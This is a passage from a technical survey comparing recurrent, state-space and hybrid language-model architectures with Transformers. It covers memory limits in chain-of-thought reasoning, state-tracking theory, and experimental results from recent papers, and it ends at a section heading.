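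The answer depends only on whether the two neighboring bits differ. Before the model reads the last edge, its state has to record whether the bits differ in each of the three neighboring pairs, because the edge could join any of them. There are eight possible patterns, so the state needs three bits. For a graph with n points it needs n − 3 bits, and again no chain of thought can reduce that number.

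A Transformer can solve the problem by writing out a walk through the graph. For 0101, the walk goes 1, 5, 3, 2, 6, 4 and then back the same way. This takes ten moves because a tree with six points has five edges and the walk crosses each one twice. For 0110, the walk goes from 1 to 5 to 4 and back, ending after four moves without reaching the other points. At each move, the model has to look in the prompt for the next edge that contains the current point.

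Wen and colleagues trained Mamba models and Transformers with 0.5 to 2 million parameters on graphs of 16, 32 and 64 points built this way. Neither architecture learned to answer directly. Writing out the walk helped both, but Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew, while the Transformers remained more accurate.

The theorem can't fully explain that fall. A graph of 64 points comes from only 62 bits, which would fit in four 16-bit numbers, and even a small Mamba model has a far larger state. A model could have answered by storing the string and comparing two bits, but it was trained on examples of a walk that requires a lookup at every move. The experiment therefore measures how well Mamba learns to use its state for repeated lookups, and Mamba failed at this long before its state was full.

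Wen and colleagues found a similar result on ordinary text. They compared the 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer Phi-1.5 with a Mamba model and a hybrid, both of which other researchers had trained to reproduce Phi-1.5's outputs. Each question needed facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, which they mixed with up to six others. They kept only questions that every model could answer from the two correct paragraphs alone. As they added paragraphs, the Mamba model's accuracy fell most, while the hybrid, with only four attention layers, did much better than the Mamba model. When the two useful paragraphs always came last, all three models' accuracy stayed stable, so distance to the facts mattered more than prompt length.

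### Mamba and its own intermediate results

A chain of thought also has to use what the model itself wrote earlier. Ren, Li and Liu (2024), in *Exploring the Limitations of Mamba in COPY and CoT Reasoning*, studied this with dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem by filling in a table of smaller results. Their main example is the longest increasing subsequence. Given the numbers 13, 32, 12, 39 and 84, the model writes, for each number, the length of the longest rising sequence that ends there:

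1, 2, 1, 3, 4

The answer is the largest value, 4. To write the last value, the model needs every earlier number smaller than 84 and the value it wrote for each. Any step may depend on all the earlier results.

Ren and colleagues began with a simpler operation called COPY, which returns the stored value from one chosen earlier position. Because old content fades in Mamba's state, a distant value needs a stronger match with the query to stand out. They proved that COPY works if the match score exceeds a threshold that grows with (1/a)^(L−1), where a is the smallest decay factor since the value was stored and L is the distance over which closely matching entries occur. Softmax attention needs a score that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

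The size of this handicap depends heavily on a. If L = 1,000, the factor is about 23,000 when a = 0.99 but only 2.7 when a = 0.999. A model that learns to forget very little can avoid most of the problem, but it then keeps content it no longer needs. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for copying to work, not a necessary one, so copying may still work when the score is lower.

For chains of thought, Ren and colleagues proved two results:

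- Mamba layers whose size grows in proportion to the length T of the chain can solve any dynamic programming problem. Each step then costs about T operations and the whole chain about T², the same order as a Transformer.
- If each step depends on at most the m previous results, layers of size proportional to m are enough, and the chain costs about mT.

With T = 32,768 and m = 512, the second case takes 1/64 as much computation as the first, ignoring constant factors. Ordinary arithmetic can fit the second case, since each step of a running calculation needs only the latest results. How much computation a recurrent model saves therefore depends on how far back in the chain each step has to reach. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't rule out a better construction that solves the general case with a smaller state.

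In the experiments, a Mamba model with 135 million parameters and a Transformer with 126 million both learned to repeat random strings, but the Transformer learned much faster. Mamba learned more slowly with about half the parameters, and narrowing its layers hurt its performance more than removing some of them. When the strings reached 40 characters, Mamba failed to learn the task within the training budget.

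On the longest increasing subsequence problem, Mamba beat the Transformer when both answered directly. With a chain of thought, the Transformer won, and Mamba did worse than it had without one. Ren and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's fixed capacity. But the problems had at most 70 numbers, which is a small amount for a state to hold, so difficulty in learning to retrieve information is at least as likely a cause. In either case, a chain of thought can hurt a model that can't reliably retrieve information from it.

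### Adding search, or one attention layer

If retrieval is the bottleneck, a recurrent model with some means of retrieval should catch up. Wen and colleagues tried two.

One is text search, in which the model writes a search pattern in its chain, a program finds the first match in the earlier text, and the result enters the chain as new tokens. The search has to be flexible, because a tool that only returns the token after a given one doesn't help with Index. A text can have the same filler token after every informative one, so the tool would always return the filler. With regular expressions, a standard language for search patterns, a recurrent model can search for "the token after the first 411 tokens" and solve all four tasks in a constant number of steps.

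The other is a single Transformer layer on top of the recurrent layers. This hybrid solves the four simple tasks without writing out any steps, and solves the tree problem with a chain of thought a little over n tokens long.

Both additions also make the recurrent model as powerful as a Transformer with a chain of thought. The proof simulates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, and uses the chain of thought as the tape. The recurrent layers compute each step and keep the machine's current position and internal condition in the model's state, which takes few bits. Each time the machine changes a cell, the model writes the cell's number and new symbol into the chain. To read a cell, it searches the chain for that cell's entry.

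With search, all models reached nearly perfect accuracy in the tree experiments, and Mamba with one added Transformer layer performed about as well as the pure Transformer. These experiments used the same tiny models and synthetic graphs. The theorem only concerns what some setting of the weights can compute. Wen and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover training, and that no training data exists for their form of search.

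Adding an attention layer also brings back a cache that grows with the chain of thought. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one attention layer of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model stores 128 MiB after 32K tokens, while one Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 MiB. Using attention in only one of every 32 layers would cut the attention cache by a factor of 32, but the total attention computation would still grow quadratically with the length of the chain.

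### What the 2026 theorems add about hybrids

One attention layer is enough if the model can write as many steps as it needs. Two theorems from 2026 cover what a hybrid can do in a single pass.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) considers a series of L lookups in which each result determines the next lookup. For example, to find the color of the key to Ana's manager's office, a model must look up the manager, then the office, then the key. A model with L + 1 full-attention layers can do L such lookups in one pass. A hybrid with L − 1 full-attention layers can't, even if 2^(3L²) recurrent layers follow each of them. For L = 2, such a hybrid has one full-attention layer and 4,096 recurrent layers.

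However, the result holds only for very long prompts. When L = 2, the number of heads times the numbers per head times the bits per number must be at most n^(1/1024). With 32 heads, 128 numbers and 16 bits, the product is 65,536, so the prompt would need at least 2^16,384 tokens. The theorem supports the idea that recurrent layers can't replace attention for successive lookups, but it doesn't limit any model that someone could build.

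Writing out steps also removes the difficulty. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a one-layer Transformer can solve the task this way, since it can write down the result of each lookup before starting the next. A hybrid with few attention layers may therefore need a longer chain of thought where a Transformer would do several lookups at once.

Merrill and colleagues proved a result that favors hybrids. In their task, the model gets a list of bits, five pointers into the list and a long series of swaps between the pointers, and must output the bit at the first pointer's final position. A hybrid can follow the swaps with Gated DeltaNet layers and fetch the bit with attention. Under a standard conjecture, a pure Transformer can't follow arbitrarily many swaps in one pass, and a pure recurrent model can't store an arbitrarily long list. Among the small models they trained, only the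 hybrid stayed accurate as the list and the series of swaps got longer. The two theorems are compatible because recurrent layers help with ordered updates, which the chain of lookups doesn't involve.

### Memory outside the model

An attention layer is only one way for a model to reach old text. Language-model agents can already open files, run searches and save notes, and these can serve as memory too. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) studied state-space models in this setting.

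Even with a chain of thought, a model with a fixed-size memory provably can't handle every length of a task whose number of likely answers keeps growing with the size of the problem, such as adding ever longer numbers. As with copying, at some length there are more answers than possible states. A single tool call doesn't remove the limit. With repeated calls to an external memory, a state-space model can in principle learn any task that a computer can solve, given suitable training examples. The learning method in that proof matches strings against the training data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will succeed.

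Models without tools are again far from the limit in practice. For example, the sum of two 1,000-digit numbers takes about 3,300 bits to store, which fit in about 210 16-bit numbers. The experiments are more informative than this limit because they test whether a model learns a procedure that still works on longer problems.

For arithmetic, the tool let the model read the text through pointers that it could move one token at a time. The text included the model's own output, so the model could look back at its earlier work. Malach and colleagues trained the models on worked examples of long addition with numbers of up to five digits. Mamba and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. A Transformer with the same training failed on numbers longer than those in the examples.

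The table shows the largest problem size at which each model was right more than about 5% of the time, and its accuracy at that size. The training examples had at most 10 digits, 10 graph points or 8 disks. In the graph task, the model had to evaluate a network of AND and OR operations, using a tool that finds every occurrence of a name. GRU is another older recurrent network, and the last row is a Transformer with a sliding window.

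| Model | Number × 1 digit | Number × 2 digits | Logical graph | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (98%) | 12 (49%) |
| LSTM | 500 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 8 (100%) |
| GRU | 500 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 8 (100%) |
| Pythia (Transformer) | 20 (79%) | 14 (12%) | 1,000 (5%) | 8 (100%) |
| Mistral-style Transformer | 13 (25%) | 20 (33%) | 500 (9%) | 8 (100%) |

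The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between rods, was much harder to extend because each added disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. Those results are the best of ten training runs for Mamba and Pythia and the best of three for the others.

The Transformers failed to apply the procedure to texts longer than those in training. Memory had little to do with this, since Pythia's attention covered the entire text. The sliding-window Transformer has a fixed-size memory, as Mamba does, and it failed too, so a fixed-size memory alone doesn't explain the recurrent models' success. The worked examples also reduced each problem to small local steps, which suits a recurrent model.

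In a coding task closer to real use, a program's main function failed to pass a variable to another function, and the model had to pass it through every function in between. Malach and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and Pythia models of 1.4 billion parameters on about 100,000 recorded solutions from each of three agents, for programs of up to 16 functions. Pythia did better on small programs, with a success rate above 90% when it learned from a capable coding model. Mamba did better on programs larger than any in training if it had learned to run the code, fix a few files and run it again. When it had learned to print all the files and make every change at once, it failed on large programs. The bug was always of the same kind, so the experiment is only weak evidence about agents that face varied problems.

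### How much memory does a real chain need?

These impossibility results all concern problems that grow without limit, but chains of thought are finite and current models have large states. The Gated DeltaNet layer's state in Olmo Hybrid holds 552,960 16-bit numbers, or about 8.8 million bits. At 15 bits per token, it could record about 590,000 random tokens, many times the length of a typical chain.

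Trained layers use their states much less efficiently. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured 32 to 36 state numbers per stored association, and at that rate a layer of this size would hold about 15,000 to 17,000 associations. That is probably enough for many chains of 32,000 tokens, since a chain rarely needs half of its tokens again, but the measurement comes from networks trained only for recall.

A fixed-size memory can also store tokens without mixing them. *State Space Attention* (2026) describes a model that stores a limited number of exact token representations and learns which to keep. On tasks with several successive lookups, it matched a Transformer as long as the needed content fit in its memory, while Gated DeltaNet with a similar amount of memory did not. The models had 20 million and 400 million parameters. The same bound still applies to this memory, so the improvement comes from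 using the available bits better.

Taking memory away from a Transformer is an easier way to measure how much memory a chain of reasoning needs. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) let a model reason for 8K tokens, then deleted everything except the question, roughly the first hundred tokens of its reasoning and the last 4K tokens. The model continued for another 4K tokens, and the process repeated. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to work this way, up to a total of 24K tokens.

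It matched or beat the same model trained with its full 24K-token chain in view on three sets of competition math problems. A model trained with only 8K tokens in total scored 5.5% lower, so the extra reasoning helped even though most of the earlier text was no longer in view. Results were slightly worse with 2K tokens carried over instead of 4K, and clearly worse with 1K, though still better than before training. The model also kept improving when allowed to reason for up to 128K tokens, while the one trained on full chains stopped improving near its training limit.

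Larger models could do some of this without training. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B kept most of their accuracy when half of a 16K window was carried over, but did worse with an 8K window. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-120B solved 161 problems this way and 159 with its full chain of thought.

Storing 4K tokens of text takes less than 9 kilobytes, under 1% of the state of one Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid. This is the best evidence that competition mathematics doesn't need a memory that grows with the chain of thought. But the model was a Transformer that could recall everything in its window exactly, so a recurrent model would have to use its state nearly as reliably to get the same result.

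### Restating facts and what it costs

A recurrent model might avoid long-distance recall by repeating the facts it still needs. If a stored value halves every 1,000 tokens, a fact restated every 2,000 tokens never falls below a quarter of its original strength. Restating also lets each reasoning step depend on recent text instead of distant text, and Ren and colleagues found that Mamba saves work when dependencies are local.

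*A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) describes a model that alternates between writing ℓv tokens of output and ℓm tokens that restate its memory. It needs a context of 2ℓm + ℓv − 1 tokens, enough for the old memory, the output and the new memory. Restating the memory also makes the chain longer. If the memory takes 500 tokens and is restated after every 1,500 tokens of new reasoning, then 30,000 tokens of reasoning require twenty restatements, or 10,000 extra tokens. If the memory takes 4,000 tokens and is restated after every 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the chain doubles in length, and a recurrent model that was twice as fast per token loses its speed advantage.

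Aghajohari and colleagues feed the last 4K tokens back in as part of the new prompt, so the model doesn't have to write its memory out again. Reading a prompt is much faster than generating text, but the model still processes most tokens twice. With their 1.5-billion-parameter model, this extra processing made the method slower than ordinary reasoning in some cases below 32K tokens. At a million tokens, the method needed 17 times fewer arithmetic operations than ordinary reasoning.

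A compact record can save a Transformer many tokens when the history is long. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B made decisions that depended on a log of 1,024 events. Each decision took about 28,000 tokens when the model worked from the log and about 1,300 when it worked from a summary of the current situation, not counting the tokens used to build the summary.

Copying errors are a bigger problem than length. If a model restates 10,000 tokens over a chain and copies each one correctly 99.99% of the time, only about 37% of chains will have no copying errors. At 99.999%, about 90% will. Some errors do no harm, and a model may correct others, but the rest carry over into every later copy.

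Restating also requires the model to know in advance what it will need, and restating can't recover a fact that the state has already lost. When Aghajohari and colleagues gave models crossword puzzles, which require remembering every word placed in the grid, the untrained models stayed competitive but showed clear limits. The list of words can grow too long for the model to carry over, and the model can't recover any word left out of the carried-over text.

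## Are recurrent layers better than attention at tracking a changing state?

A fixed-size state is poorly suited to recalling distant text, but it should be good at state tracking, which means following a quantity or arrangement through a long series of updates. Examples include working out what a variable holds after a program has run, or where the pieces stand after forty chess moves. Each update applies to the result of the previous one, and a recurrent layer processes text in the same order. If it can track these updates inside its state, a recurrent model might not have to write them out, and its chains of thought could be shorter than a Transformer's.

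### Three bookkeeping puzzles

Researchers study state tracking with small puzzles. In parity, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s, where each 1 flips a light switch and each 0 leaves it alone, and must say whether the light is on at the end. Modular addition replaces the switch with a dial that has n positions, and each token turns the dial by some number of positions. In permutation composition, each token rearranges a row of objects, and the model must say where they end up. S₃, S₄ and S₅ are the sets of all rearrangements of three, four and five objects, and they contain 6, 24 and 120 members.

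Parity and modular addition have a shortcut because the order of the tokens doesn't matter. For parity, a model can count the 1s and check whether the total is even. Tracking a series of rearrangements has no such shortcut because order matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB.

Many everyday tasks contain the five-object puzzle, and *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that chess is one of them. If the text gives only the start and end square of each move, a fixed sequence of twelve moves makes two pieces trade places and leaves the others where they were. A model that can follow any such game can therefore follow any series of swaps. But standard chess notation may make the task easier.

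### Why a fixed number of layers may not be enough

Complexity theorists compare such problems by the circuits that solve them. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. In the class TC⁰, the depth is the same for inputs of any length, but each gate can read any number of inputs and test whether at least k of them are 1. In NC¹, each gate reads only two inputs, and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

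Parity is in TC⁰ because threshold gates can count. Permutation composition is in NC¹ because a circuit can combine neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 takes ten rounds and a list of 2,048 takes eleven. For five or more objects, nobody knows of a fixed-depth circuit that can do this. If one existed, every problem in NC¹ would also have one. Most theorists believe this is impossible, but no one has proved it.

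A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, and earlier work proved that TC⁰ circuits can reproduce everything it computes in one pass. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, no single Transformer can track five objects through swap lists of every length without writing out intermediate steps.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that Mamba has this problem too, even though it updates its state at every token. At each step, Mamba multiplies each number in its state by its own decay factor and adds a new value. Each number in the final state is therefore a sum of the added values, each scaled by the product of the later decay factors. The order of multiplication doesn't affect these products, and a TC⁰ circuit can compute them all at once, so updating step by step gives Mamba no extra power. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves the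 same limit for models that calculate with much greater numerical precision.

The limit also appeared in training. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal measured how many layers were needed to reach 90% accuracy on puzzles with 60 possible states. An ordinary recurrent network needed one layer at every length. When the order of the inputs mattered, Transformers and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, even on a puzzle that TC⁰ circuits can solve. The Transformer always needed at least as many layers as Mamba, and often more.

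### Flipping and rotating the state

Mamba also fails at parity, which is well inside TC⁰. Dankowiakowski and Ronca (2025) trace this in *Metric Automata Theory* to the shape of Mamba's state space, which can't keep even and odd clearly separate. Mamba's decay factors are always positive, so they can shrink a number in the state but never change its sign.

DeltaNet's correction can change the sign if β is allowed to exceed 1. Leaving aside the new value it writes, the layer computes M ← M(I − βkkᵀ), which multiplies the part of the memory along the key k by 1 − β. That factor is never negative when β is between 0 and 1. When β = 2, it is −1, so the transition has an eigenvalue of −1 and the update reflects the memory along k.

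This is enough to compute parity. The state starts at 1, and the layer sets β to 0 for every 0 and to 2 for every 1. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the state becomes −1, −1, 1 and then −1. The final negative sign means the number of 1s is odd.

A reflection can also swap two objects. If the state is (1, 2, 3) and k = (1, 0, −1)/√2, then k·k = 1 and the update with β = 2 gives (3, 2, 1). One DeltaNet layer can therefore track any sequence of swaps if each token is a single swap.

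*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) proposed extending the range of β to 2. Language models avoid values above 2 because parts of the state would grow at each step, making the model unstable. Merrill and colleagues used the extended range in Olmo Hybrid, while Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear kept β below 1.

A dial needs a rotation, because repeating a reflection just undoes it. Two reflections in a row make a rotation, and if their mirrors are at an angle θ to each other, the rotation is by 2θ. DeltaProduct applies several updates per token, so it can make a rotation, but this takes two updates. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses complex numbers to rotate pairs of numbers in the state directly. Its layer solved modular arithmetic almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

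Complex KDA, which Siems and colleagues introduced in September 2026, adds the second reflection with little extra computation. KDA already multiplies each channel by its own α, and letting α range from −1 to 1 allows that step to flip some channels and not others. With α = (−1, 1), β = 2 and k = (1, 1)/√2, the state (1, 0) first becomes (−1, 0), and the reflection then turns it into (0, 1), a quarter turn. Another update gives (−1, 0), and after four updates the state is back where it started, so the layer can count modulo four. Gated DeltaNet can't make a quarter turn in one update, because its single α flips either every channel or none.

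### What rotation gains in practice

Siems and colleagues proved that one Complex KDA layer can track the state of any puzzle whose moves combine like a finite group of rotations in three dimensions (a finite subgroup of SO(3)). This includes all the rearrangements of four objects, which match the 24 rotations of a cube acting on its four long diagonals. It also includes the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, which match the rotations of an icosahedron.

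If a layer's transitions never enlarge the state and each head's state takes only finitely many values, that layer alone cannot track the order of five objects when each token can be any of the 120 possible rearrangements, however many heads it has. This is harder than tracking a list of single swaps. Three Complex KDA layers can track any finite problem of this kind, and the known construction for DeltaNet uses four.

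Siems and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences of up to 32 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The model with extended ranges for both α and β kept working on S₃ well beyond the training length. It also did best on S₄, though its accuracy fell at long lengths. Extending only α or only β left accuracy on long S₃ sequences at about 0.2, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that tracks only whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd would get the same score. On the icosahedron puzzle, training from a random start failed even though a solution exists, but it succeeded when a smaller model started close to the solution in the proof.

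The same extension made little difference to ordinary language ability. Siems and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Complex KDA averaged 54.06% accuracy over nine common-sense and reading tests, and their KDA model averaged 54.09%. A Transformer that other researchers trained with the same recipe averaged 50.86%. In separate runs at several scales, both KDA and Complex KDA outperformed a Transformer that Siems and colleagues trained themselves. Since ordinary KDA also has the advantage over Transformers, that advantage doesn't depend on rotation.

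The models did learn to use rotation, mostly in their first two layers, and Complex KDA ran at 96% to 97% of ordinary KDA's speed. But Complex KDA may do worse when combined with attention layers. On FDA, the document-extraction test, the hybrid with Complex KDA scored 58.9%, compared with 64.8% for the hybrid with ordinary KDA.

Programming tests should depend more on state tracking than common-sense questions do. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, distilled a 4-billion-parameter Transformer into models with Gated DeltaNet layers, with and without the extended β. Average accuracy on four programming tests was 75.6% with it and 75.5% without it. Short programming exercises may involve too few updates for the extended β to matter.

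### How much power parallel training allows

Developers could instead use an older recurrent network with a nonlinear update, which can track the state in any of these puzzles with one layer, but they mostly don't because it has to process its training text one token at a time. Layers like DeltaNet have linear updates, which a computer can combine in pairs, like the rearrangements above, to process a whole text at once.

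*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out how much this requirement limits expressive power. Each class in the table contains the ones above it, though nobody has proved that they are all different.

| Class | Typical hard problem | Architectures |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | Deciding whether a count is even | Transformers, Mamba |
| NC¹ | Composing rearrangements of five objects | Linear RNNs that only move and scale the entries of their state |
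| PNC¹ | Checking the sign of an entry in a long product of matrices | DeltaNet, RWKV-7 |
| L | Following a path through a graph | RNNs with nonlinear updates |

All linear recurrences fall within PNC¹, which adds ordinary arithmetic to NC¹. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, a parallel computer needs about three times as many sequential steps for a PNC¹ problem as for an NC¹ problem. A nonlinear network likely needs 16 to 20 times as many. DeltaNet and similar layers are thus a good deal more powerful than Transformers, with a modest loss of parallelism.

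The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues trained models on inputs of size 1 to 100 and tested them on sizes up to 300. DeltaNet and RWKV-7, another linear RNN, learned to multiply long series of small matrices and did nearly as well on series longer than those in training, while Transformers did poorly. On the graph task, every model learned the task at the training sizes, but only the nonlinear network stayed accurate on larger graphs.

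The proofs let the numbers in the state gain digits as the text grows, but real models use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Dankowiakowski and Ronca note that even theorems about finite precision rely on simplified arithmetic, and that two similar theorems define it differently. Rounding errors matter most when a layer has to reuse the same state thousands of times.

### Small errors that the layer can't remove

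Mamba, DeltaNet, KDA and their relatives all multiply the state by one term and add another, and both terms depend only on the current token. This is called an affine update. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) proved that an affine update that tracks a puzzle exactly can't also correct errors in its state.

Parity shows how a nonlinear update can correct drift in the state that an affine update would preserve. Suppose 1 stands for "on" and −1 for "off". Two flips must return 1 to 1 and −1 to −1. The only affine rule h ← ah + b that does both has a = 1 and b = 0, so a state that has drifted to 1.1 stays at 1.1. The nonlinear rule h ← tanh(2h) has stable fixed points near 0.96 and −0.96, so repeating it moves a state that has slipped to 0.80 to 0.92, then 0.95, then 0.96.

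When an affine layer can't remove errors, they add up. On a dial with six positions, neighboring positions are 60° apart, so the state is closer to a wrong position once it is off by more than 30°. If every turn goes 0.1° too far, this happens after 300 turns. Letting the state decay doesn't help, because decay also brings the correct positions closer together.

Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 tokens and recorded the longest test, up to 1,000 tokens, on which each stayed at least 90% accurate. These are the results for two-layer models, taking the best of several settings and random starts:

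| Layer type | Parity | Dial with six positions | Rearranging three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 60 | failed |
| Mamba-3 | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| KDA | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Affine RNN with a full transition matrix and token-dependent gate | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Nonlinear RNN (tanh) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

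(The parity scores of Gated DeltaNet and KDA suggest that these versions allowed β above 1.)

Parity is a weak test of error correction, because the sign of the state stays readable even when its size drifts. On the other two puzzles, most affine layers failed within a few hundred tokens, though the sixth row shows that one can last much longer. Chung and colleagues measured how fast the states for different answers blurred together, and this rate predicted when each model would fail, with a correlation of 0.87. The theorem doesn't mean that affine layers fail at the lengths they train on, and the experiments covered only abstract puzzles, so a language model trained on long texts may do better.

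Uncertainty causes a related problem. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) considers a model that has to track probabilities because it can't observe every update. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be under either of two cups, and then one cup turns out to be empty. A linear layer can set that cup's probability to zero, but it can't raise the other from one half to 1, because that requires dividing by the total. If the cups may then have been switched unseen and one is again found empty, the total halves again. After twenty rounds it is below one millionth. This problem doesn't arise when every update is certain. It also doesn't arise when the text states the full current situation, because the layer can then clear its state and store the new one.

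### Does this shorten the chain of thought?

A chain of thought can also state the full current situation. Writing "the dial is at 4" commits the model to one exact position, which the layer can use to replace an imprecise state with an exact one. A Transformer that records every step of a 10,000-step update would write 10,000 notes. A recurrent model that tracks the state reliably for 200 steps could in principle write one note every 200 steps, or 50 in all. The saving depends on how far the model can go before it drifts and whether it learns to skip the notes it doesn't need.

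*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) predicts from theory that recurrent layers should help most with tokens that depend on ordered updates, such as the value of a variable in a program, and that attention should help with tokens that repeat visible text or close a bracket.

Rawat, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs*, tested this division of labor on instruction-following and reasoning versions of Olmo 3, a Transformer, and Olmo Hybrid. Both are 7-billion-parameter models with closely matched training. One task was the pointer-swapping problem, which Merrill and colleagues proved a hybrid can solve in a single pass. Yet the instruction-following hybrid scored 32% to 43%, below the Transformer's 43% to 53%. The hybrid still needed to write out steps to do well. The reasoning versions of both models did far better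 on easy cases, then declined together as the task got harder.

Among the reasoning versions, the better model depended on the task. In a simulation of 32 particles and 32 successive collisions, the hybrid was right 94% of the time and the Transformer 49%. At 64 particles and 64 collisions, the hybrid still scored 75%, while the Transformer increasingly ran out of tokens before answering. The Transformer did better on an arithmetic task that required looking up many earlier variables, scoring 56% to the hybrid's 30% at the hardest setting.

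The collision result is the best sign so far that a recurrent state can support a long chain of updates. The Transformer often ran out of tokens, which fits the idea that it needs more written steps. But most of the failed chains had fallen into repetitive loops, which is a different problem from tracking the state correctly but taking too many steps. Rawat and colleagues mainly measured accuracy and the share of readable answers, so their results don't show whether the hybrid reached its correct answers in fewer steps.

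## How do hybrid models combine attention with recurrent layers?

A hybrid model uses recurrent layers to keep a running summary of the text and a few attention layers to retrieve exact details from it. Very few attention layers may be enough in theory, since Wen and colleagues proved that adding one to a recurrent model lets it solve lookup tasks that it can't solve with a fixed-size state alone. Designers choose how many attention layers to use, where to put them and how much of the text each one can read, and these choices largely determine how much compute and memory a long chain of thought needs.

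Trained hybrids do roughly divide the work between the two kinds of layer, with attention handling retrieval. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off the attention layers in the hybrids RecurrentGemma and Jamba-Mini 1.6. Retrieval accuracy fell to 0%, and better prompts didn't help the recurrent layers take over. With only 15% of the attention heads active, retrieval stayed nearly perfect, but performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped to 84% of its usual level, so the other heads were evidently useful for something besides retrieval.

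Hybrids can also be better than pure Transformers at some kinds of retrieval. *Retrievit* (2026) reports that hybrids beat both Transformers and state-space models at finding an item by the sequence of tokens before it. The hybrids also learned from less data and did better on longer texts. Transformers were still better at finding an item by its position. A chain of thought usually refers back to a name or an expression and seldom to a token's position, so finding items by the tokens before them is probably more useful for reasoning.

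### Layers stacked in a repeating pattern

The most common layout stacks the two types of layer. Jamba, which AI21 Labs introduced in 2024, was an early large example, with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. It also has mixture-of-experts layers, which hold many small subnetworks and run only a few of them for each token. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Jamba needs 4 GB of KV cache for 256K tokens, while a comparable Transformer needs 32 GB. This eightfold difference is expected because only one in eight of Jamba's attention and Mamba layers is an attention layer.

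NVIDIA (2025) used the same idea in its Nemotron 3 family. The smallest model, Nemotron 3 Nano, has 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 mixture-of-experts layers and 6 attention layers, 52 in total. The larger models follow a similar pattern, with 88 layers in *Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) and 108 in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA describes the attention layers as global anchors that let any token draw on any earlier one.

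These attention layers also store unusually little per token. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists 32 query heads but only 2 key-value heads of dimension 128. At 16 bits per number, one attention layer stores 1 KiB per token, and all six store 6 KiB. A chain of 32,768 tokens therefore takes 192 MiB, about a 21st of the 4 GiB it takes in Llama-3-8B. Having fewer attention layers reduces the memory by a factor of 5.3, and having 2 key-value heads instead of 8 reduces it by another factor of 4. A Transformer could also use 2 key-value heads.

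In long reasoning chains, the recurrent states take up less memory than the attention caches. The dimensions of a Mamba-2 layer in Nemotron 3 Nano imply a state of 524,288 numbers, or 1 MiB at 16 bits, so its 23 Mamba-2 layers need 23 MiB. The key-value caches of the six attention layers exceed that after about 3,900 tokens.

Stacking also helps with long texts. Transformers usually mark each token's position by rotating its key and query, which works poorly at positions beyond those in training. Mamba layers process tokens in order and so carry information about position, which let NVIDIA leave the rotation out. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the base version of Nemotron 3 Nano scored 74.5 at 128K tokens, 66.0 at 512K (the longest training length) and 54.2 at a million. Its recall declines gradually as the text gets longer, even though the attention layers can read all of it.

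NVIDIA reports that this design is much faster, though the comparisons don't isolate its effect. With 8K tokens of input and 64K of output, Nemotron 3 Ultra generated text 5.9 times as fast as the Transformer GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6, but only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, which is also a hybrid. The models differ in size, and NVIDIA ran its own on different serving software from the others. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives a similar margin over another Qwen hybrid, 1.9 times the throughput of Qwen3.8 Flash-Next.

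### What a smaller attention share saves

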